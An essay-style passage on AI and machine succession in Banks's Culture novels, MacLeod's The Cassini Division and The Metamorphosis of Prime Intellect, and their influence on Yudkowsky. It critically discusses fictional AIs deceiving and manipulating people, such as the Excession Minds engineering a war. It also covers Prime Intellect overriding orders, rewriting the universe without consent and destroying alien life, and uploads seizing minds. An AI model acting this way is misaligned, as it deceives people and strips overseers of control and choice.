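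A few AIs turn out to have personality problems. The Culture lets them choose between cooperating in their own redesign, accepting a more limited role, and going into a restricted exile. It treats human offenders similarly. It offers a murderer treatment and a *slap-drone*, a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. The essay doesn't say what happens to a Mind that refuses all three options. According to Boris the Brave's *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), an essay on its author's website, *Excession* shows that a Mind occasionally drifts far enough to go rogue, and the Culture destroys it. The Culture tolerates milder cases, which it calls Eccentrics.

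In principle the Culture is very democratic. Anyone may propose a vote on anything at any time, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. If an issue concerns a single habitat, everyone it affects can vote. A supervising machine usually carries out the decision, and humans take turns as go-betweens. Votes count for less aboard a starship, because the ship is the body of the Mind that runs it. Starships don't need their humans, whose status Banks places somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites". But he writes that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests ask for more parkland or a detour to watch a supernova.

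The right to leave seems to protect people better than the right to vote. Before the war with the Idirans, an empire of religious conquerors, the Culture's ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. Those that voted against war declared themselves neutral, and many of their people never rejoined. But they left with the Minds that ran their homes. Someone who disagreed with every Mind could take a ship without one, though Contact might follow to make sure the owner didn't pose as a god on a less advanced planet.

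### Would an AI find self-copying boring?

Banks asks why any advanced civilization would want to fill the galaxy with itself. Unless something stopped it, a *von Neumann machine*, which makes copies of itself, would eventually leave nothing else in the universe. "Where is the fun in that?" Banks asks, because he thinks interest comes from turning the unknown into the known. A universe of identical copies would therefore repel "any self-respecting AI". He suspects that humans fear these machines because humans half share the obsession with spreading everywhere, whereas an AI would think the idea mad and, worse, boring.

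*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009), an essay on what makes a long future worth living, gives a reason to doubt this. It doesn't mention Banks or the Culture, which Yudkowsky discusses directly in *Amputation of Destiny*. He ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. People don't get bored of breathing or of the act of thinking, but they want novelty for its own sake in the things they do and learn.

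Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being need not get bored. Every agent must divide its effort between using the best method it knows and looking for a better one. Boredom could be what the need to look feels like, and Yudkowsky agrees that evolution probably gave it to humans for this purpose. As an example of a mind that doesn't need boredom, he imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it puts much of its effort into finding better ways to harvest stars and bend wire. As this research yields less, the machine does less of it, until it just repeats the best method it has found. It has explored exactly as much as was useful without ever wanting a change.

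The Minds would find self-copying dull only because their designers gave them an appetite for experience. Banks says this a few paragraphs before he claims that AIs in general would find it dull. Even an upload can do without boredom, as Egan's Peer does. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* doubted that the taste for novelty is a general human trait, because plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. If humans vary this much, it would be strange for every possible AI to agree with Banks.

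Banks also argues that a single-minded machine would not last long against beings with broader minds. He admits that self-copying machines break out now and then, probably by accident, but thinks these beings would alter the machines' software a little and make friends with them. This assumes that the broader minds are stronger, which is more plausible in the Culture's galaxy than as a general rule, because older civilizations there are already on watch with a lead of thousands of years. A planet that built its first superintelligence would have no such neighbors to count on. A narrow goal also doesn't imply narrow abilities, since the paperclip machine can be as inventive as its goal requires.

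A dislike of monotony may stop the Minds from turning the galaxy into copies of themselves, but it doesn't explain why they are kind, and it could also make a powerful mind dangerous. The essay calls the galaxy inexhaustibly interesting to AIs, but in an interview with Gizmodo about his 2008 novel *Matter*, Banks said that the Culture and its equals "have nowhere to go" and nothing of real substance left to win. Both can be true of a mind that has plenty to look at but nothing left to achieve, and such a mind might well take up meddling. Banks told The Courier, a Scottish newspaper, that the Culture's computers play the part of Greek gods, who are capricious and enjoy playing with human lives.

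### AIs that leave at once

*Look to Windward* (2000) explains, in a passage that Fetlińska discusses, that the Culture's AIs reflect the character of the civilization they came from. Their builders had a practical motive, since it would be foolish to make a mind greater than their own that loathed them. Other civilizations have tried to build "perfect AIs" with no trace of their makers' outlook or morality, but these decide almost immediately to *Sublime*.

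To Sublime is to leave the material universe for good. Banks told Roberts that those who Sublime enter a state of pure energy in the compressed dimensions that string theory proposes, and insisted that this was not religious. Whole civilizations Sublime once they are advanced enough. The Culture could but won't, because Banks considered Subliming selfish and the Culture wants to stay and improve the physical world. Gizmodo's *Iain M. Banks explains why the Culture will never end* quotes his last interview, with the Guardian in 2013, in which he still held this view.

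If perfect AIs always leave, intelligence alone gives a mind no reason to stay with the people who made it. Whatever keeps the Minds around must be something they inherited. But Banks also told Roberts that what we call human values, such as empathy, altruism and the relief of suffering, are really "sentient values". If they came with sentience, a perfect AI would have them too, and at least some perfect AIs would stay to help, as the Culture does. *Look to Windward* is closer to Yudkowsky's view, in which a mind cares about people only if something in its origins made it care. Boris the Brave reaches a similar conclusion by pointing out that the novels contain plenty of superintelligences outside the Culture that don't share its ethics.

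The idea that minds without inherited values would leave has its own weakness. Leaving is itself a preference, and such a mind has no obvious reason to prefer it to staying or to converting the nearest planet to some other use. Their departure is convenient for Banks, as the silence of the Powers is for Vinge.

If a civilization passes its character on to its machines, that character needs to be good. The Culture's humans meet that standard, but Banks doubted that real humans could match them. In *Chris Mitchell meets the relentlessly imaginative Iain.M Banks*, he said that people in the Culture are "just too nice" and have altered their genes to become reasonably sane. He told Roberts that our own species might first have to find and remove any genes for xenophobia. Vinge had the same worry about minds derived from humans. Banks also hoped that people might invent AIs more decent than themselves,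 but he didn't explain how a quarrelsome species would build them. It could try to pass on only its better traits, but someone would have to decide which traits those are.

Fetlińska argues that the Minds look after people because they resemble them. Like people, Minds have strong feelings, depend on their bodies and love to tell stories. One ship in *Excession* says it had a duty to get to know its passengers, and that anyone with this duty soon becomes fascinated by people. It has favorites, keeps in touch with them after they leave, and gossips with other ships about whose careers and love affairs turned out well. In the short story "Descendant", an intelligent spacesuit says "Call it sentiment" when asked why it carried its owner's body for thirty-four days after he died, although it would have traveled faster without him.

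These are the warmest passages in the series, and they make the Minds' affection convincing. But the skill that lets a Mind sympathize with people also lets it deceive them. Fetlińska acknowledges this when she writes that the Minds' playfulness includes a love of intrigue and of getting others to do things for fun. A ship that follows people's lives as stories may also be tempted to interfere in them.

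### The conspiracy in Excession

In *Excession*, a perfectly black sphere appears at the edge of Culture space. It seems to be older than the universe, and nobody can find out what is inside it. An informal group of Minds called the Interesting Times Gang takes charge of the Culture's response. Meanwhile the Affront, an expansionist species that is systematically cruel to its subjects and to its own females and young males, takes over a store of mothballed Culture warships and uses them to claim the sphere.

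Members of the Gang have set this up. They find the Affront's cruelty intolerable and believe the Culture has a moral duty to end it by any means, so they manipulate the Affront into stealing the ships to give the Culture an excuse for war. The war that follows is brief. The sphere sends a wave of destructive energy toward a ship named the *Sleeper Service*, which in desperation transmits a complete copy of its own mind into the sphere. The wave stops and the sphere vanishes. It turns out to be a sentient being that tests whether civilizations are ready to learn what lies beyond the universe, and it concludes that these are not.

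The plotters hate cruelty, as most readers do, which makes them very different from the Blight or the paperclip machine. Their victims are among the most repulsive beings in the series. Banks judged the plotters more harshly than this suggests, and compared some of the Minds in the book to barbarian kings who hear of gold in the hills. But even with pure motives, they would have tricked a whole civilization into a war, whereas the Culture had voted openly on fighting the Idirans. A vote held after the theft of the warships would have rested on a lie that no human voter could detect. A machine successor can therefore share human values and still not let humans decide anything.

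The Culture's respect for private thought helps make the plot of *Excession* possible. Thoughts and memories are practically the only private property the Culture recognizes, and reading the mind of a human or machine without permission is the worst of bad manners. The rule protects people from Minds that could easily know everything about them, but it also keeps Minds from searching one another for bad intentions. Boris the Brave concludes that the Minds "have not solved alignment", the problem of making sure that an AI wants what its makers want, and that they find out about a bad Mind only when it acts. One ship, the *Grey Area*, does read minds, so the others call it *Meatfucker* and avoid its company. The machines keep order among themselves largely as the humans do, through gossip and snubs, which is rather alarming given that some of them are warships.

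The novel's human story has the same problem on a smaller scale. Forty years earlier, the *Sleeper Service* encouraged a love affair between two passengers, Dajeil and Genar-Hofoen. After several changes of sex, each was pregnant by the other. When he was unfaithful, she attacked him and killed the child he was carrying. She has lived alone on the ship ever since, keeping her pregnancy suspended. The ship blames itself, so it refuses to help with the sphere unless the Gang delivers Genar-Hofoen to it for a reconciliation. When Dajeil says that she doesn't want to see him, the ship's avatar curls up on its seat and cries that it has brought him all this way just for her.

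The ship's remorse seems genuine, and it doesn't override Dajeil's refusal by force. It is normally careful about consent, and arranges its Stored passengers into tableaux based on famous paintings only if they have agreed to pose. But it uses an interstellar emergency as leverage to settle its guilt over two people's private lives. Things end well for both by their own standards. She finishes her pregnancy and stays with the ship, and he receives the body of an Affronter because he prefers their company to the Culture's. People have less to fear from the *Sleeper Service* than from a tyrant, but they can do little to stop it from interfering in their lives when it means well.

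### Pets or citizens?

Boris the Brave deliberately reads the novels against Banks's intentions and concludes that the Culture keeps its humans as pets. The evidence is mostly how alike these humans are. The Culture's population is thousands of times Earth's and descends from several species, so it should contain every kind of person. Yet it apparently has no sociopaths and has to hire an outsider when it needs one. Its cults are tame, and nobody raises an army of clones, though the technology would allow it. Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games* (1988), counts as a rare misfit because he is competitive and finds most of the Culture dull, but he shares nearly all its values. Boris the Brave infers that the Minds must be controlling the population, probably through its genes.

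The Minds may exert some of their control through language. They invented Marain, the Culture's common language, to encourage certain ways of thinking. Alan Jacobs notes in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009) that Gurgeh's personality changes when he spends a long time abroad speaking the language of a crueler empire, and that a drone is watching for this change. Banks admitted to Roberts that a language built to promote clear and humane thought isn't really neutral.

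Boris the Brave is also suspicious of Special Circumstances, the part of Contact that handles espionage and dirty work. It employs human agents even though a Mind could build avatars that would do the job better, perhaps only so that humans can feel they matter. On this reading, the founding Minds fixed the Culture's values thousands of years ago, and everything since has preserved them. The humans are immensely wealthy but lack what people want once they are comfortable, such as justice and self-determination.

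Banks defended the Culture as a place where nobody has power over anyone's livelihood. He told Roberts that you could search all of it and never find downtrodden masses on whom everyone else's comfort depends. People make things and take on tasks because they enjoy them, and nothing is compulsory. To Conyers he repeated the line about humans as passengers, pets and parasites, but added that they in a way give the Minds a reason to live. The machines can do everything better "except be human", so humans needn't compete. He found the idea of a human captain commanding a ship's AI as comical as a flea bossing a person about. He was generally proud of the Culture, and answered "La Culture: c'est moi" when Roberts asked how far his books endorsed its point of view.

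Banks and Boris the Brave disagree less about the facts of the Culture than about how to judge them. Banks conceded that people on an average Orbital would strike us as rather alike, but he thought that altering one's genes to become sane and kind was an achievement. Boris the Brave sees it as breeding for docility. It matters who chose the alterations. Banks dates the basic ones to the Culture's foundation and says that some people refuse them, or change themselves so much that they can no longer interbreed with the rest, which are options that pets don't have. The missing clone army is harder to explain, because Banks says only that having one child each is a convention and doesn't discuss what would happen to someone who wanted a million. Boris the Brave's method also rules out the simplest explanation for human spies, which is that Banks wanted human heroes.

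The novels support the claim that nobody in the Culture has to obey anybody much better than the claim that its humans govern themselves. A Culture human controls nearly everything about his own life, including whether to leave, but has very little say in where the civilization is going. Banks told Roberts that the technology is "absolutely at the command of the humans", but he immediately included drones and Minds among those in command, and by technology he meant the machines that can't think or feel. The Minds count as people, so his remark doesn't place them under anyone's control.

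It's reasonable to prefer the Culture to any existing country and still see this as a loss. Banks seems to have felt some of that loss. He told Mitchell that humanity could find its own salvation, and that it would be "a bit sad" if machines were our only real form of progress. He described the Culture to Conyers as a symbol rather than a blueprint. It was a symbol of socialism, so the enthusiasm of several technology billionaires for the books is rather surprising. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) discusses that enthusiasm.

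Comfort also leaves some wants unmet. In *Look to Windward*, a famous composer is due to give a concert on an Orbital, and anyone there could attend a perfect simulation of it. People want to be there in person so badly that they reinvent money, trading seats for dinner invitations and camping trips with people they can't stand. Gurgeh cheats in a game because he can't bear to miss a perfect win. Jacobs takes such episodes as evidence that no society can abolish scarcity. According to the appendix to *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the only desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is the urge not to feel useless. Contact's good works exist largely to satisfy that urge.

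### A culture that spreads

In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath uses this need to explain the whole civilization. He starts from Richard Dawkins's idea of the *meme*, a piece of culture that survives by getting people to copy it. In the past, cultures competed mainly by helping societies to function. Roman ways spread because Rome had a strong army and good administration. Once technology has solved the problems of food, crime and defense, one culture works about as well as another, and the most contagious one wins. A culture that offers endless parties, long life and drug glands has an obvious advantage.

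But people who can be anything have no basis for choosing what to be. Work used to give their lives a purpose, and a hobby can't replace it, because little changes if you give up a hobby. Heath sees two common responses to this problem in modern societies. Some people return to a traditional identity, often a religious one. Others make freedom their highest value and try to bring it to everyone else. The Culture has chosen the second response. Contact, its missionary service, steers less advanced civilizations so that the side that shares the Culture's values wins. The Culture calls this doing the right thing, but to an outsider it looks as if the Culture is reproducing itself. Heath compares the Culture to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet, except that Banks has the reader cheering for the Culture.

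The argument explains the Idiran War well. The Idirans expected such a frivolous people to give up quickly, but the Culture fought on until 851.4 billion beings were dead. Heath thinks it kept fighting because defeat would have destroyed its only source of meaning, just as it would have destroyed the Idirans' faith. A politician in *Use of Weapons* has a related suspicion, that the Culture believes every civilization should be run by its machines, and he says that "fewer people want that". If he is right, Contact spreads the rule of Minds along with freedom and tolerance.

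Contact's record partly supports a less cynical view. The Culture secretly encouraged reform among the Chelgrians, a species with a rigid caste system, and set off a civil war that killed billions. Afterward it admitted responsibility. Banks told Roberts that the guilt was real and that the disaster changed the statistics Contact uses to make decisions, making it more cautious. Neither guilt nor caution would be necessary for a meme. Yet the same novel ends with a Culture weapon torturing a Chelgrian plotter to death, then staying to watch his body in the sea, with nobody else there to frighten. Jacobs wonders whether Banks was carried away or meant to show that something in Special Circumstances had gone wrong.

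Heath goes too far in writing that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself. Banks says that Contact avoids turning other societies into miniature Cultures and doesn't encourage immigration, because that would look too much like colonialism. The Culture could easily have converted the Earth in 1977, but left it as a control group, as a scientist would, or anyone who wanted to know whether the interference was helping. One of Heath's readers also objected that every society tries to pass itself on, so by this standard every society is like the Borg.

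A more modest version of Heath's argument survives these objections. Banks told Mitchell that many civilizations reach the Culture's level, and even its kind of utopia, but don't last long. Some of the most advanced civilizations Sublime and no longer influence anyone. The Culture stays because it believes it has good works to do, so it is still there to spread its values thousands of years later, even if it has no desire to spread. Banks thought an AI would laugh at a machine that only made copies of itself, but his Minds may belong to a society that similarly copies its way of life instead of its hardware.

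## Two novels that reject machine succession: The Cassini Division and The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect

Banks was proud of the Culture, where machines look after people and most people enjoy it. In two other novels of the 1990s, humans turn against the machines and win. The heroine of Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) regards a civilization of uploads on Jupiter as dangerous software and wants to exterminate it. In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which Roger Williams wrote in 1994 and published online in 2002, a computer that obeys Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics makes everyone immortal, and a woman sets out to undo what it has done.

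MacLeod and Banks were friends and helped with each other's books. In *Response*, MacLeod (2015) recalls that the climax of an early draft of *Use of Weapons* came in the middle. He suggested telling the main story in order and the flashbacks in reverse, and Banks rebuilt the novel that way. MacLeod's machine successors have none of the affection for people that Banks's Minds have.

### The fast folk of Jupiter

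In *The Cassini Division*, a group of transhumanists known as the Outwarders settle around Jupiter late in the twenty-first century and upload themselves. They copy other people's minds by force and make the copies work on a wormhole. They take the moon Ganymede apart for raw materials. Then they lose interest in the physical universe and retreat into virtual worlds, while their computers keep sending viruses toward the inner planets. Allbery (2023), in *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod*, explains that the viruses shut down nearly every computer on Earth, though politics, religious fundamentalism and plagues also contributed to the collapse that followed. The survivors call the uploads and their descendants the *fast folk* because they think much faster than people.

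By the twenty-fourth century, thirty billion humans live in the Solar Union, a socialist society without money or a state. Its computers are mechanical, with parts a few nanometers across, because the fast folk can infect anything electronic. The Cassini Division, an elite force, guards Jupiter and destroys anything that rises out of its atmosphere. Ellen May Ngwethu, an officer who has lived for centuries, narrates the novel. The fast folk are becoming active again, and she wants to destroy them before they can act. More of them are stored on New Mars, a capitalist world at the other end of the wormhole, so she also needs a physicist who can get her through it.

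### Ellen's doctrine

Ellen believes that an upload is only a recording, and that running it on a computer produces a simulation of a person with no experiences. A Goodreads review of *Die Cassini-Division* points out that she makes backups of herself before dangerous missions, but she and her colleagues load them only into cloned bodies. Even then, she thinks the person who wakes up is a copy of the original. She has no objection to recording a mind and starting it again, so her position depends on the claim that living brains can produce consciousness and computers can't. Readers who have followed the thoughts of Egan's Copies from the inside will want an argument for that claim.

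She also has a moral theory, which the Solar Union calls the *true knowledge*, that would let her kill the fast folk even if they were conscious. In the novel's history, Japanese and Korean bonded laborers worked it out from the only philosophy in their camp library, which included old copies of Marx, Darwin, Nietzsche and Herbert Spencer. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2015) quotes Ellen's summary at length in *The free development of each is the condition of the war*. According to the theory, all life survives by using up other matter and other life, might makes right, and nothing matters except what matters to you. People should work together when their interests coincide and fight when they conflict. The Union founded its socialism on these ideas, because workers who cooperate are stronger than anyone who might exploit them.

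When Ellen applies the theory to the fast folk, she reflects that humanity is evil "from any non-human point of view" and hugs her wickedness "in a shiver of delight". This seems inconsistent with her other belief, that the fast folk are programs without experiences, because such programs would have no point of view from which anyone could look evil.

### Who counts as "us"?

Ellen's main opponent is Mary-Lou Smith, a delegate of the Solar Council, who asks of beings more powerful than humans, "Why should more power mean less good?" Ellen falls back on the most basic thing she knows: "Because good means good for us!" Smith agrees, and then asks who "us" is. She says humans and posthumans are all machines with minds in a mindless universe, so they have reason to work together if they can. In her view, they become "us" and "them" only if cooperation is impossible.

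This reply is strong because Smith accepts the true knowledge and uses it against Ellen, rather than asking her to pity the fast folk or respect their rights. In a passage the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes in Washington Monthly, Smith says that two centuries of conflict have led Ellen to exaggerate struggle at the expense of cooperation until the doctrine has become a lie. Many citizens of the Union were born after the war began and don't share Ellen's hatred.

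Shalizi thinks Ellen loses the argument unless she can destroy the fast folk, which would leave nobody to cooperate with or fear. That exception exposes a weakness in the true knowledge. Whether an attack is right depends on whether it succeeds, so Ellen can't use the theory to decide what to do until she knows who would win.

Ellen does account for the weak in her doctrine. She says that babies and many animals have power over people because people value them, and that natural selection has built this concern so deeply into human nerves that nobody can even wish to change it. A reader of Shalizi's essay called this a cop-out. In a future where people can rewire their own brains, they can also choose whom they care about, and they might care only about those with the right kind of face. The same worry applies to the fast folk, who have been editing themselves for much longer than anyone in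 the Union.

### How the book ends

The Union gives the fast folk a chance, but they cheat by trying to take over every mind they can reach, and the Division destroys them. Ellen finishes the novel on the far side of the wormhole, thousands of light-years and thousands of years from home. She settles in the asteroid belt near New Mars and starts building a new socialist society among the capitalists.

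Farrell gives two reasons why the fast folk could not be trusted. They died or turned into something else so quickly that the threat of later punishment meant little to them. And once they left Jupiter, they would become so much stronger than humans that no promise they made beforehand could bind them. He compares the second reason to the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational states sometimes go to war. A state that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise not to abuse its strength, so its rivals may prefer to fight now.

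This is a better argument than Ellen's own because it works equally well if the fast folk are conscious. But it would also justify destroying a peaceful civilization on Jupiter, which couldn't prove it was peaceful. And the fast folk had a similar reason to strike first, since the Division kept forts in orbit around Jupiter and destroyed whatever tried to leave. The ending shows that Ellen was right to distrust these particular uploads, but not that they had no experiences or that killing them would have been acceptable if they had kept their word.

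The ending also challenges the view that everyone acts from self-interest. David Reid, a leading capitalist on New Mars, points out that the Union could have let the fast folk escape through the wormhole and ravage his planet instead. "What are socialists for?" he jokes. A reader commenting on MacLeod's *Response* thought this scene consistent with the true knowledge, because someone can have an interest in what happens to others. That reading preserves the theory but removes most of its harshness, since caring about the fast folk could then count as self-interest too.

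### Does MacLeod agree with Ellen?

Reviewers have mostly assumed that MacLeod doesn't believe in the true knowledge himself. Allbery thinks it probably isn't his own philosophy, and Fantasy Literature's *The Cassini Division by Ken MacLeod* notes that he makes fun of Ellen at several points, including the climax. In a companion piece to his first review, The Bactra Review's *The Cassini Division*, Shalizi doubted that MacLeod believed it, based on MacLeod's Usenet posts.

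In a 2000 Locus interview, *Morality, Mortality, Mentality*, MacLeod came closer to Ellen's view than these readers expected. Someone had called her the most evil protagonist in the universe, and MacLeod replied that she wasn't evil from a human point of view, and that no other point of view matters to us. "Ellen's belief is mine," he said, meaning that humans are their own moral arbiters and that nothing is good except what is good for us. He saw morality as a matter of sympathy, which requires some shared emotional capacities, and he saw no reason to expect it to reach beyond humans. He concluded that people have no obligations to non-human entities "of any kind whatsoever".

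MacLeod's conclusion goes further than his argument. A dog shares some emotional capacities with people, such as fear and affection, but an upload starts out with all the emotional capacities a person has. If morality depends on what two beings share, then how the Union should treat the fast folk depends on how much of their humanity they have kept. Danny Reviews' *The Cassini Division* (2003) observes that even they have some continuity with their past. MacLeod was talking about aliens when he drew his conclusion, and he didn't say in the interview that uploads lack experiences. In the novel, the uploads turn out to be conscious, so Ellen is wrong on this point.

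In 2015, MacLeod described a milder purpose for the true knowledge, which was to defend "very moderate social democracy" in the most tough-minded way he could, though he added that Ellen herself would not be satisfied with so little. He had found most of the idea in the work of Dora Marsden, a feminist editor who wrote in 1914 that all growing things are aggressive. He combined this with a line from Robert Heinlein's *Starship Troopers* that describes the vote as a form of force. If the vote is force, he reasoned, ordinary people have every reason to use it in their own interest, even when moralists tell them to respect the free market.

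So MacLeod shares the premises of Ellen's ethics but not necessarily her conclusions, and he gave Smith the better argument. In *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, Shalizi (1999) enjoyed the book enormously but couldn't say whether Ellen was humanity's savior, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both.

The SF Encyclopedia traces the description of the Singularity as "the Rapture for nerds" to a character in *The Cassini Division*. People quote the phrase to suggest that the Singularity is a religious fantasy, but in the novel the nerds do undergo it. Farrell identifies their ancestors as extropians, and real extropians were discussing the book on their mailing list by October 2000. One of them asked why a story about Jupiter had a title from the rings of Saturn. S. J. Van Sickle replied with Ellen's explanation that naming a military force after a dark gap in those rings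 had seemed a good joke.

### A machine that obeys the Three Laws

Roger Williams, a programmer in New Orleans, began *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1982 and put it aside because he didn't know how to end it. He started again in 1994. The book contains extreme sex and violence, most of which has little bearing on its argument about machines.

A researcher named Lawrence builds a series of thinking computers called Intellects. At a public demonstration in the second chapter of Williams, in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a reporter asks Intellect 39 what would happen if machines competed with people for resources. It answers that harming people is impossible for it, and explains the Three Laws:

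1. A robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey humans, unless they order it to harm another human.
3. A robot must protect its own existence and stay ready for action, unless this conflicts with the other two laws.

The reporter then asks Prime Intellect whom it would save if Lawrence were drowning half a mile from shore and a convicted murderer were drowning a quarter of a mile out. Prime Intellect answers that it would save the murderer, because it would be more likely to succeed. Lawrence is proud of this reasoning, which he never taught it.

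Lawrence's precautions don't protect anyone from a machine that obeys the Laws perfectly, because they address only what others might do with a machine that lacked them. He won't work for the military. He also keeps his source code secret, believing that anyone who removed the Laws from an Intellect would probably leave it unable to speak or reason.

A company called ChipTec offers Lawrence chips that exchange signals instantly by exploiting a loophole in quantum mechanics. He uses them to build Prime Intellect, whose processors are each more than ten thousand times faster than a human nerve cell. Soon afterward, a gunman opens fire in a television studio where Lawrence is appearing, and Prime Intellect stops letting him appear in front of live audiences. When he orders it to cooperate, it says, "I cannot," because the First Law has overridden the Second. Lawrence finds this annoying but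 also very good.

The refusal does no damage because Prime Intellect can only stay off the screen at this stage. Then it studies the quantum effect in its own chips and learns to rearrange matter at will. Vinge had accepted that strict rules might make a machine safe, though less capable than its rivals. Prime Intellect is almost omnipotent despite its rules, and it grows more dangerous as it gains power because it can act on every kind of harm it notices.

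### What each law does

Most of the story follows from the words "through inaction" in the First Law, which require Prime Intellect to prevent every injury and death it can. It saves Caroline, an old woman dying of cancer, and then abolishes death altogether. Williams explains on his page for the book that Lawrence hadn't realized how much harm such an intelligent machine could perceive, or what it might have to do to prevent it.

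To protect everyone all the time, Prime Intellect replaces the physical universe with a simpler one, an event that the characters call the Change. It stops tracking every particle and stores only the properties of things that matter to humans, in roughly 10<sup>81</sup> bits of memory. People's thoughts continue as before, but their bodies and surroundings are now data under the machine's control. This comes close to uploading all of humanity without permission, which Prime Intellect doesn't need because obedience ranks below preventing harm.

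Under the Second Law, Prime Intellect must obey people whenever obedience won't hurt them, so people in the new world can have almost anything they want. The exceptions are a permanent death and a return to the old universe, where people died. Intellect 39 had said that its owner's orders would come before other people's, but this doesn't give Lawrence real control over the machine, because any order that could reverse the Change would expose people to harm.

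Six hundred years later, Caroline is the thirty-seventh oldest person alive and a champion "death jockey". Death jockeys compete to die in elaborate and painful ways. By contract, Prime Intellect does not rescue them until the instant of death, when it restores them completely. It allows this because it has decided that temporary harm is acceptable if the person wants it. Caroline exploits this rule to take revenge on an old enemy, tricking the woman into torturing herself until she loses her mind. Prime Intellect therefore fails even at preventing harm, because it checks whether people have consented but not whether someone manipulated them into consenting.

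Once every human life depends on Prime Intellect, the First Law already gives it the strongest possible reason to preserve itself, so the Third Law hardly matters.

Prime Intellect's worst act also follows from the First Law, which protects only human beings. It discovered life on distant worlds and destroyed it as a possible threat to humanity. It had to by its own logic, because the law forbids inaction and leaving a possible threat alone would count as inaction. Nobody ordered the killing, and most people never knew about it. Intellect 39 had already shown the law's gap at the demonstration, when it said it would accept destruction to save a human but not a fly.

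In a 2004 review for *IEEE Security & Privacy*, a computer security magazine, Marc Donner wrote that *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* brings out "the essential contradictions" in Asimov's laws, a line quoted on the novel's Goodreads page. Obeying people can indeed conflict with protecting them, and the Laws settle that conflict the same way every time, but much of the disaster involves no contradiction. The aliens die because the Laws don't cover them, and the physical universe disappears because no law requires the machine to keep it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, includes the novel in a list of recommended books on his website.

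### Why Caroline wants it undone

Caroline can have anything, Williams writes, except the sense that her life has meaning. She already hates the world after the Change, and when she learns about the aliens, she decides to confront Lawrence. She has to make a long, difficult journey to reach him, and it seems to be one of the few things in centuries that she couldn't get by asking. In the seventh chapter, she nurses a sunburn aboard a ship and plans a boat that may take her years to build.

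Caroline seems to object mainly to being unable to die, more than to immortality or comfort. Egan's citizens in *Diaspora* and the people of the Culture can live as long as they like in similar comfort, and most of them seem happy, but they can also choose to die. Prime Intellect lets Caroline suffer as much as she likes but never lets her die. Allowing people to die would meet much of her objection, but Prime Intellect would break the First Law each time someone did.

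Lawrence can't help Caroline by giving an order. But as they talk, she works out how to force Prime Intellect to undo the Change, and they do it together. They wake up young and naked on an Earth with no other people and no trace of anything people made. They walk to the Ozark Mountains and have children, hoping to restart the human race. Lawrence dies forty-two years later and Caroline thirty-one years after him.

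On a plain reading of the ending, everyone else is gone. Billions of people had been living in Prime Intellect's world, and some of them must have liked it. Nobody asked them whether it should end, just as nobody had asked them about the Change. Williams sympathizes with Caroline's complaint, and he describes the book's future as one with no war, sickness or fear "and nothing to do". He also makes her vengeful and shows the harm her victory does. A reader can agree with her about the machine and still think she had no right to decide for everyone else.

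### Two different objections

Ellen objects to the successors themselves, while Caroline objects to what a successor does for her. If the fast folk had offered humans honest help, Ellen's only reason to attack them would have been that they weren't human. One passage in *The Cassini Division* predicts that if the posthumans are merely tolerant, humans will live "on wildlife reserves", and some sentimental posthumans will campaign for human rights as people now campaign for spotted owls. Caroline is better off than that, because Prime Intellect puts human safety above everything else, but she still finds her position unbearable. A more loyal machine would ease much of Ellen's fear but would not help Caroline.

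Prime Intellect, the machine that Caroline overthrows, also resembles Ellen. It acts as if "good" means "good for us", counts only humans as "us", and destroys other minds because they might one day be dangerous. Ellen could hardly object to its destruction of the aliens, and neither could anyone who believes, as MacLeod said in 2000, that people owe nothing to beings that aren't human. Smith could object that Prime Intellect never tried to find out whether the aliens and humans could work together.

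The Three Laws cover little beyond keeping people alive and giving them what they ask for, and human values include more than that. Lawrence gave his machine a sincere but far too narrow version of human concern. Caroline's solution has a similar fault. On her deathbed she tells her eldest daughter about Prime Intellect and swears her to secrecy, so her descendants will grow old and die without knowing that anyone ever had a choice.

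## How the novels entered Eliezer Yudkowsky's thinking about AI

Lawrence, the programmer in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, learns too late that he gave his machine too narrow a version of human concern. In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky thought nobody would need to give a superintelligence human concern, because it would find the right goals by itself. By 2001 he was writing about how to build good goals into one. He read Vinge, Egan and Banks in those years and often mentioned them in public, which makes his case the best documented among readers who went on to work on AI risk.

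### *True Names*, then Egan

Yudkowsky grew up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's 1990 book about scientists with extravagant plans for the future. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a mailing list post from September 1998, he recalls that he wanted to become an upload, walk through his favorite fictional worlds and build his own planet. Then he borrowed Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. On page 47 he read that the arrival of greater-than-human minds would bring history to "a place where extrapolation breaks down". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work. Within months he had written an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", which he was citing by December 1996, when he was seventeen. He later said that he had gotten large parts of it wrong.

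The sentence on page 47 comes from Vinge's own commentary, not from a story. Yudkowsky was therefore drawn in by a novelist's argument, close to the one Vinge made at the NASA symposium in 1993. The novels influenced him in other ways, including his vocabulary. By November 1996 he was discussing *A Fire Upon the Deep* on the mailing list and using its word for superintelligences, "Powers".

Yudkowsky had read Egan by September 1998. Ten years later, in *Complex Novelty*, he named the early Egan as his favorite science fiction author and *Permutation City* as his favorite of the early books. A LessWrong post about Egan's later satire of such readers, *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, quotes Yudkowsky as calling *Permutation City* "simply the best science-fiction book ever written" and saying that *Diaspora* "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity".

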